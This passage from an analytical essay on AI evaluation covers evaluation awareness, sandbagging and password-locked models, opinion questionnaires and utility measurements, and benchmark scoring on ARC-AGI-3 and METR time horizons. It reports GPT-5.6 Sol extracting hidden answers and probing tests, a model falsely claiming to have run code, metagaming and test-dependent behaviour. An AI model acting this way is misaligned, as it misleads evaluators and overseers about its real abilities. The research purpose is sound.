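The same result held in an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect that full training had on this behaviour. The same limited training had no effect on angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model. Models learned nothing when too few parameters could change, and the differences disappeared when too many could.

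These tests measure what a model tends to do, since all of these models are able to write an angry reply. To test for a skill by comparison, evaluators need a second model that lacks the skill but otherwise resembles the first, and one rarely exists for a new and unusually capable model. In the auditing game, the only comparison model was Llama-3.1-8B. The blue team became less confident in fine-tuning as a test because Llama gained 10 points on the reasoning tasks.

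If users can download a model and train it themselves, a safety assessor should worry about any dangerous skill that training on one example brings out, whether the example revealed the skill or taught it. That distinction matters more when users can only send prompts, because the assessor then needs to know what the model could already do before the training.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

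Many ordinary tests contain signs that they are tests, though none contains a secret password. A model that recognised these signs could do worse because of them, as Cedar did when its password was absent. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

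Measurements of awareness also vary with the prompt. Li and colleagues chose up to five of 20 versions of the question for each model. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the transcripts as tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but more than 89% when asked where the conversation came from. Using one fixed set of questions for every model, as an earlier study did, would have lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

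*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found at least three that were only weakly related: a signal in the network's internal activations, the model's own classification of texts as tests, and how easily rewriting a text changed that classification. The model's classifications mostly followed the format typical of benchmarks. A model that classifies every four-option question as a test will usually be right, but it may be responding only to the four options.

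Li and colleagues treat their direct question as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They acknowledge that this assumes honest answers, which a sandbagging model might not give. Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without writing so. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, which found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs. They also cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on its own tests of the model, where the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. They cite a 2026 Apollo Research blog post as well, which reports that a related kind of reasoning called metagaming emerged in OpenAI's model o3 from reinforcement learning that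 aimed only to improve its capabilities.

### What awareness does to a score

A model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. To learn whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to alter the recognition and see whether behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing the internal signals linked to awareness changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour. This is evidence about propensities, and it doesn't show that ordinary models score lower on capability tests when they recognise them.

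A model's awareness that it is being tested could, in principle, raise or lower its capability score. The model might sandbag, or it might use that awareness to cheat. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic post about Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, as an example of cheating. Unless the model cheats, its awareness is no reason to doubt a success. A model that multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly can do so whether or not it has recognised the test, so awareness mainly makes low scores doubtful.

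When a test measures a model's propensities, both good and bad results are doubtful. A model may refuse a harmful request because it recognises the test, but comply when the request is real. It may also do something harmful in a simulation because it has inferred that nobody will be hurt. A high rate of good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence about real use than a high mathematics score.

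An evaluator needs to know whether she has measured capability or propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that propensity tests often measure capability too when some situations are harder than others. For example, a model that doesn't carry out a complicated fraud in a simulation may be unwilling or unable to do it.

### Masks, finks and repeated tests

A mask stops a disposition from showing, while a fink adds or removes the disposition itself during the test. A password-locked model has the same parameters whether or not the password is in the input. If we identify the model with its parameters, as Harding and Sharadin do, it keeps its capability when the password is missing, and the lock is a mask inside the network. On Choi's view of built-in interference, the locked model would lack the capability. But then a password that asks the model to read the problem carefully would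 have to give it the ability to write programs, which is hard to believe.

If a model underperformed because it recognised a test, this would also be a mask. Like Martin's electro-fink, it would be set off by the test itself, but the model's parameters wouldn't change. In a test of propensities, a model that behaves well only when it recognises the test is closer to the styrofoam dish, which breaks without being fragile. The test conditions mimic a good disposition that the model lacks.

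Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. If it teaches the model a skill while testing for it, it acts as a fink, like the machine that makes a dead wire live when someone tests it. Harding and Sharadin would say that the high score belongs to a new model. But an evaluator who has the parameters can retrain a copy of the original model with fewer examples, or with examples from another task, to check whether the first round of fine-tuning taught the skill.

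Repeating a test under the same conditions doesn't help against a mask, so the evaluator has to compare results with and without the suspected mask, as Turyn recommends. Greenblatt and colleagues could do this easily because they had chosen the password. Someone who suspects evaluation awareness has to guess which features of the test the model recognises.

Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having another model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original replies still affected whether the conversation looked like real use, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. If a model's score stays the same in more realistic conditions, it is less likely to be doing worse because it recognizes the test, but it may still be reacting to a sign that the evaluator hasn't noticed. Taylor and colleagues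 therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on examples from the evaluation to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any.

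## Questionnaires about a model's opinions and personality

Researchers use questionnaires about opinions and personality to get a profile of a model, such as "left-leaning" or "cautious", that sums up many propensities. They usually give the model a test written for people and score its answers as they would a person's. These questionnaires have no correct answers, so researchers can't bring out a model's politics or personality by training it on correct answers, as they can with a skill it has hidden.

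### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, but they can't stay neutral. A weighted sum of the answers places them between left and right on economics, and between libertarian and authoritarian on social matters.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 articles that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. In ten of them, the prompt pressed the model to pick one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues removed this pressure and tested ten models at temperature zero. Four models never picked an option, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral, picked one for only 47 of the 62 propositions. The researchers read 100 of the responses in which the model picked no option.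 In 95, the model wrote that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

Pressuring models to choose an answer worked only on some models. GPT-4 hardly ever gave a usable answer, even when told that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The Llama 2 models chose an answer when simply instructed to, but mostly didn't when the prompt also included such threats.

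For the remaining experiments, the researchers used two models that nearly always chose under pressure. They asked for the model's opinion in ten slightly different wordings. Then they dropped the four options and asked for free text that took a clear stance, such as a blog post or an opinion piece. The table counts propositions, out of 62:

| | GPT-3.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Picked an option without pressure | 1 | 47 |
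| Agreed in one wording and disagreed in another (four options) | 23 | 14 |
| Agreed in one wording and disagreed in another (free text) | 13 | 10 |
| Mostly agreed with four options, mostly disagreed in free text | 19 | 23 |

When asked for its "thoughts", GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, but it disagreed when asked for its "view". On the economic scale, which runs from −10 on the left to 10 on the right, Mistral scored −3.6 when asked for its perspective and −6.0 when asked how it perceived the propositions. For both models, the two most distant results were farther apart on the political chart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in 2020. But both models scored as left-wing and libertarian with all ten wordings of the prompt.

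No proposition changed in the opposite direction, from mostly disagreement when the model had four options to mostly agreement in free text. This looks more like a habit of agreeing when choosing from options, or of disagreeing when writing freely, than a change of politics. Röttger and colleagues report that the free-text answers were generally more right-wing and more libertarian. That may only reflect the wording of the propositions, since disagreeing with a left-wing statement moves the score to the right. They also mention that Hartmann and colleagues negated the propositions and found that GPT-3.5 then looked much more centrist, which would also happen if the model tended to agree with whatever it read.

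These models date from 2023, but researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using it by citing David Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction on different political tests. The paper claims only to measure positions on this test, which fits Röttger and colleagues' advice to make local rather than global claims about a model's opinions.

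### Answer formats and cultural values

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found similar instability in five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with answers from 15 countries, and converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

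That shift is smaller than it sounds, because countries' averages lie close together and people within one country usually differ by more than the averages do. On questions with four options, one step is worth 0.33, so moving one step in the same direction on a third of the questions shifts the average by 0.11. The shift is still too large to say which country a model most resembles.

Khan and colleagues also tested values indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which applicant they preferred, using 100 pairs of letters for each of six cultural dimensions. Using a scale with four or six points instead of five had little effect, below 0.09 on every dimension. Asking for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 on the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks, but only 0.015 on attitudes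 to hierarchy. However, asking for reasons changes more than the format, because a model's answer to any question can change when it writes out its reasoning first.

When the researchers told models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers were on average six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With automatically optimised prompts, they were still about twice as far. Part of this gap may come from comparing a model's single answer with a national average, which tends to lie nearer the middle of the scale.

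### Preferences that become more consistent with scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty, then showed them in pairs to 23 models and asked which outcome the model would prefer. They asked each question ten times in most experiments, and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

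They then tried to place all the outcomes on one scale of utility, which measures how strongly the model favours each. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If it mostly chose the third over the first instead, no set of averages could fit all three results.

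The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models' preferences were circular (x over y, y over z, z over x) in fewer than 1% of triples, whereas random choices would be circular in a quarter of them. The researchers could predict the utilities from the network's internal activations, and did so more accurately in larger models. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed similar across seven languages, and when the questions contained typos, were reworded, labelled the options differently or followed long extracts from software projects.

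Coherent choices don't by themselves show that a model values anything. A model that always chose the longer description would also never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The translations make such a superficial rule unlikely, but a model that predicted what a typical person would choose could pass all of these tests.

The most widely quoted result is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues inferred this ratio rather than asking for it directly. They fitted a curve, U = a ln N + b, to the utilities of saving N lives in each country, and calculated which numbers of lives had equal utility. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in b gives a ratio of ten to one, and half that difference gives about three to one. A modest error in the utilities can therefore change the ratio a lot, although the order of the countries may still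 be right.

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o, using a four-point scale and a five-point scale. The model had to favour one country on the four-point scale, and it again valued lives unequally. The five-point scale had a neutral midpoint, which the model chose in every comparison.

### How both results can hold

The two groups measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues compared results from different wordings using correlations, which don't change when every answer shifts by the same amount. Suppose a model gives four policies 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 in one format, and 0.15 more to each in another. The correlation between the formats is 1, even though the shift is larger than the 0.114 difference between countries.

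Averaging can also hide instability. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90% of the time when x comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. These results can be correctly described as a 40-point effect of order, using Khan and colleagues' approach, or as a 70% probability of preferring x, using Mazeika and colleagues' approach, which averages over the two orders. That average may fit neatly on a scale with the averages for other pairs.

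The neutral option is harder to interpret. GPT-4o tends to favour some countries when it has to choose and to declare them equal when it doesn't, and these dispositions are compatible. Khan and colleagues treat the unequal values as a product of the forced choice. But a model trained to sound even-handed would also pick the midpoint, regardless of what it chose when forced. To find out which disposition matters in practice, someone could ask the model to rank requests for aid from different countries and check whether its forced choices predict the ranking. The midpoint experiment covered only one model and one topic, so it gives no evidence about whether the other preferences are consistent.

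Results from tests of a model's conduct can also depend on wording, though the evidence is thin. In 2026 a small team spent five days rephrasing prompts from tests of honesty, flattery and willingness to persuade, and gave them to 14 models. The team found few consistent patterns. More capable models weren't reliably steadier, and bigger changes to a prompt didn't reliably have bigger effects. On the flattery test, nearly all the models changed more when the team reworded a prompt than when it repeated the same one. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently increased flattery, mostly in weaker models.

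The team warned that it had used only seven basic prompts, that many scores were close to the top or bottom of the scale, and that singling out the one clear pattern risked cherry-picking. It also ran each reworded prompt only four times. If a model is honest half the time, the standard error of four yes-or-no results is 25 percentage points, so small effects would have gone undetected.

### No best result to take

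An evaluator testing a skill can keep the best score from many prompts, because a success is usually stronger evidence than a failure. This doesn't work for propensities, including opinions. There is no more reason to treat the most left-wing of ten results as the true one than the most right-wing. An extreme result shows only what someone can get the model to write, not what opinions it tends to express.

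Some researchers have treated forcing a model to choose as a way to elicit its hidden biases. Röttger and colleagues reply that if a model takes sides only when forced, we can't conclude much about it from the side it takes. This reply is slightly hasty, because training may have taught the model to deny having opinions while it still favours one side in the articles it writes. Pressure might then reveal that bias. But the researchers who built password-locked models knew what level of skill they were trying to recover, whereas nobody knows beforehand what opinions, if any, a model is hiding. It is therefore hard to tell whether a prompt has revealed an opinion or supplied one.

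### What a profile could consist in

Some philosophers hold that beliefs and desires are dispositions. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies several such theories to computer systems. According to Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. These definitions don't require any particular internal structure, so a program could meet them. The paper's example is a character in a simulated town, controlled by a language model with a written memory. The character had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked them what they would like to do there, which would be hard to explain without mentioning the goal.

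A questionnaire provides much weaker evidence. Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so a single answer fits many combinations of the two. A model that agrees that the rich pay too much tax may be disposed to act as if this were true, or only to agree with whoever is asking. To tell these apart, we would have to see what it does in other situations, such as drafting a budget.

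Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief also involves dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences, and that anything with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline case of a believer. People can be borderline cases too. Someone may say that flying is safe and yet grip the armrest at every take-off, and it seems pointless to insist that he either believes it or doesn't. Even if we ignore consciousness, GPT-3.5's answers about sex outside marriage make it a borderline case, so we no longer have to choose between its "thoughts" and its "view". But most models would be borderline cases on most disputed questions, and knowing this doesn't help anyone predict the next answer. A defender of the account can add a list of the conditions in which the model agrees and disagrees. That would be useful, but we could then make predictions from the list without calling the model a borderline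 case.

Alternatively, the opinions may belong to a character the model is playing. Röttger and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that a language model without further training is best seen as a role-player that can produce many characters. If so, asking for the model's own opinion makes little sense. Röttger and colleagues think the models they tested fall between a role-player with many characters and a single stable character, because training on human preferences gives a model default positions. On some propositions, the models gave the same answer regardless of how the question was worded.

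Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, develop this idea further in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One odd result they cite as evidence is that a model trained to slip security flaws into code may also start expressing a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code. They argue that the two kinds of training select different characters, because someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is only following instructions.

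For questionnaires, this would mean that an answer describes the character that a particular prompt brings out. A request for a blog post may bring out a blogger with firmer opinions than the Assistant's. But the theory can explain almost any result, because it can attribute consistent answers to the character and inconsistent ones to a poor portrayal of it. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and did it badly. We need an independent way to tell when an answer reflects the character and when it reflects a poor portrayal. The network's activations might provide one. Marks and colleagues cite work that found activation patterns for traits such as sycophancy and showed that changing these patterns changed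 the model's behaviour.

They are themselves unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a task the model usually prefers, and tails meant one it usually avoids. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this experiment, the model before its assistant training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant training had therefore affected text that the user, not the Assistant, was supposed to be writing.

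A sceptic can say that a model has no profile, only a pattern of responses to different contexts. Khan and colleagues are close to this view. They describe outputs as largely constructed in response to the way researchers ask, though they allow that values may be stable in some narrow cases. "Mistral is left-wing" would then be shorthand for its answers to certain prompts, much as relational theories of colour define a colour relative to a viewer and a light. But some summaries also predict answers that nobody used to make them. Mazeika and colleagues used their estimated utilities to predict choices in comparisons they had held back, and the predictions were better for larger models. If a few numbers estimated in some contexts predict the choices in others, something about the model stays the same across those contexts. The sceptic can accept this and still refuse to call it a value, but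 the disagreement with the dispositional account is then mainly about the word.

### Measuring a propensity as a position on a scale

Questionnaires about opinions and personality lack correct answers, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues write questions that have them. In their simplest example, a model has to choose between a red pot and a blue pot, and the correct choice is the one with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference for red does. Each question can therefore be answered correctly by models whose propensity falls within a certain range, and a model's successes and failures show where its propensity probably lies.

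They write the probability of success as

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), θ is the model's level, l and u are the ends of the band, and a sets how sharply success falls off outside it. The first σ is small when the level is too low and the second when it is too high. The factor A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. GPT-4.1 estimates the band for each question from written guidelines, and the researchers then find the θ that best fits the model's results.

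The earlier choice between a certain $10 and two gambles has a band from −3 to 1, where higher numbers mean more caution. With no system prompt, GPT-4o scored −1.34, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, and a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 1.10. If a starts at 1 and is adjusted for the width of the band as the researchers propose, the formula gives success rates of 99% for GPT-4o, 63% for Llama 3.2 and 49% for the R1-trained model. Llama 3.2 fails by taking too much risk, and the R1-trained model by taking too little.

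The researchers measured 12 models on four scales: preference for red over blue, risk, introversion, and readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. They tested each model without a system prompt and with seven system prompts, which ranged from strongly encouraging one extreme to strongly encouraging the other. In most cases the measured level followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9, but one model's introversion hardly followed it (0.12).

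Adding the propensity bands to the questions' demands on capability improved predictions of success mainly on benchmarks left out of the fitting. The researchers tested this on six existing benchmarks, none of them designed to test propensities. For a benchmark left out of the fitting, the bands raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average, a statistically significant improvement. For new questions from benchmarks used in the fitting, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily have been chance.

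So they measure a model's position on a scale separately for each system prompt. This method suits questions about risk, where arithmetic determines the best choice, but it can't be applied directly to questions such as whether sex outside marriage is immoral. A single number may also misrepresent a model whose behaviour varies. If a model is reckless on half of the questions and timid on the other half, the best-fitting level may lie in the middle, where the formula predicts sensible choices that the model never makes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge that describing a model may require two numbers.

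They call the level without a system prompt the model's default. It is a convenient reference point, but few users of chat products interact with a model that has no system prompt.

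## One model with several published scores

Anyone who publishes a test result has to choose the test conditions or publish more than one result. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model two scores on one benchmark, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. That June, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had published three estimates for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The largest was more than 20 times the smallest, although all three came from a single set of runs that METR scored by three different rules.

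### The same games in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning.

Each game has several levels. The score for a level compares the number of actions the model took, a, with a human baseline h, roughly the median among the people who completed that level:

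level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where people take 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels in as many actions as people and then gets stuck therefore scores 40%, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. A low score may mean that a model can't solve the games or that it needs more actions than people to solve them.

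ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games. It tested each game on ten people and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. So the 100% figure for humans is closer to a best result over several people than to an average.

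A language model needs software that shows it the grid and passes its chosen action to the game. The Standard harness does this in the same way for every provider's models. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the private reasoning it produced before each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long, which engineers call compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort:

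| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two published headline scores are the best in their columns, so they also differ in reasoning effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so the small differences in the Provider Adapter column may well be due to chance.

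The effect of the harness depends on the effort setting. The harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by more than 80 at low effort, partly because scores can't rise above 100%. Jo and Wilson's equation, which adds up separate effects for settings, context and so on, doesn't fit results like these because there is no single harness effect to subtract from a score.

The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7% run. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect with Sol, which produced six times as many tokens when the harness discarded its reasoning, because it had to work out the game again before every move.

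### Why ARC Prize compares models on the lower score

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for comparisons because it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to write down. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

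The case against other harnesses in *ARC-AGI-3* rests on tests before the launch. On a version of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game it scored 0% both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that gains from specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The example is not ideal, because neither game was among the three that the harness builders had to work from, and the harness clearly helped on one of the two. But it does show that a strategy people have written into a harness can account for nearly all of a score. ARC Prize also released a program, a mimicker in the philosophers' terms, that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

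The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games. In July, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can switch on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He was answering OpenAI, which had found that retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in its products, and it argued that the official harness was hiding what Sol could do.

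This is a good objection to the idea that identical conditions must be fair. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to use the same procedure for people and machines. A person remembers what she was thinking two moves ago, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test on memory. But neither harness matches the human test on note-taking, because the models can write notes and the human testers had no scratch pad.

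With two harnesses, it is also easy to compare the wrong scores. OpenAI launched Astra with the 99.9% figure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

The July claim that Sol beat Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2% also compared scores from different games. Sol's score came from the 25 public games and Opus 5's from the private ones. It isn't clear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder, whereas ARC Prize's current policy describes the public ones as harder. With the same harness, Sol did better on the public games than on the private ones.

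### Three estimates from one set of runs

METR reports a model's results as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then gives the model six runs at every task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task that takes people t hours is

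P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls off and h is the horizon, since P is one half when t = h. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks and 20% of its runs on 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has b = 1 and h = 4 hours.

A model with a four-hour horizon may reliably succeed on some four-hour tasks and reliably fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its success depended more on the task than on chance, though both played a part.

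The problem with GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

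To see how much the treatment of cheating can matter, suppose the invented model still succeeds in 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate on the long tasks is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. The table gives the resulting horizons beside METR's estimates for Sol:

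| Cheating runs | Invented model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 4 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 8.5 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | 1,250 hours | over 270 hours | not given |

The invented model's last figure is so large because the model succeeds on 70% of the longest tasks. The curve never drops to 50% within the range of the test, so the horizon depends on extending a nearly flat curve far beyond any task the model attempted.

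METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, measures how long a task Sol completes without cheating, given how it tends to behave. This is the relevant measure for a customer who would reject the work if she learned that Sol had cheated. But it mixes capability with propensity, because a run in which Sol cheated on a task it could have solved counts the same as a run in which it failed a task it couldn't do.

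A score that counts cheating as success measures what Sol can get past an automatic marker by any means. It is weak evidence of how Sol would do on jobs with no hidden answer to steal. But breaking into a test is also a skill, and a safety assessor may worry about it more than about Sol's programming ability.

Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated is meant to show how well it does when it works honestly. The result is trustworthy only if the tasks on which it cheated were otherwise like the rest. If Sol cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, the discarded runs would otherwise have been failures, so the estimate is too high. Harding and Sharadin's protocol has a similar risk when it discards outputs in which a model wasn't trying.

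If Sol had been unable to cheat, each of those runs would have ended in either a legitimate success or a failure. Its horizon would then lie roughly between the first and last estimates, but one is 11 hours and the other is over 270, so the range is too wide to be much help.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several informative long tasks. Even the lowest depends on catching the cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a new template might give a different horizon under the standard rule without any change in Sol's programming skill.

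METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This evidence was enough for a rough judgment of whether Sol was far beyond other leading models, which was all the question required. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

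Honest models are also hard to measure near the top of the scale. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, so its estimate of 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

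New tasks can change old results too. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and changed its testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, which a time horizon measured on automatically marked software tasks wouldn't have predicted.

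### Token limits and tools

The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a model's score can depend heavily on how much reasoning it does. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. It scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, which is higher than its score at low effort, so more reasoning does not always improve the score.

Other evaluators have tested Astra without chain of thought (CoT), meaning that it couldn't write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its 50% horizon in these conditions at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and cites an estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. We can't compare these figures with METR's for Sol, which are in hours, because the models and tasks are different. Someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning needs to know how much it can work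 out without writing anything down, so the tightest token limit is the right one for that purpose.

Spending limits can also affect a model's score. METR checks after its runs whether the model had a sufficient token budget. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but each of Astra's runs cost more than $17,000. If ARC Prize had stopped each run at the cap, it would probably have published lower scores for the same model. ARC Prize also ends a level once a model has taken five times as many actions as the human median. This limit affects scores much less, because a level that took that many actions would earn at most 4%.

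Tools change both the model's approach and its performance. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights and predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the grid. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter.

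### The network, or the network with its harness

The same parameters produced Astra's 62.7% and its 99.9%. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters, so on their view Astra had the same capability in both tests and the Standard harness masked some of it. The best argument for this is that the Provider Adapter only keeps Astra's earlier output from being lost. Astra still had to discover the rules of each game and make the plans itself.

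One argument for considering the whole system is that the network can't play a game by itself. Other software has to sample an output, send it to the game and return the new grid. Even a fixed prompt and a rule about what to carry over to the next turn amount to a simple harness. In March ARC Prize described its official scores as scores without a harness, but it now calls its standard arrangement a harness. There is no result for the bare network to compare the others with. People also use Astra inside some product, so the behavior of the whole system is what affects them.

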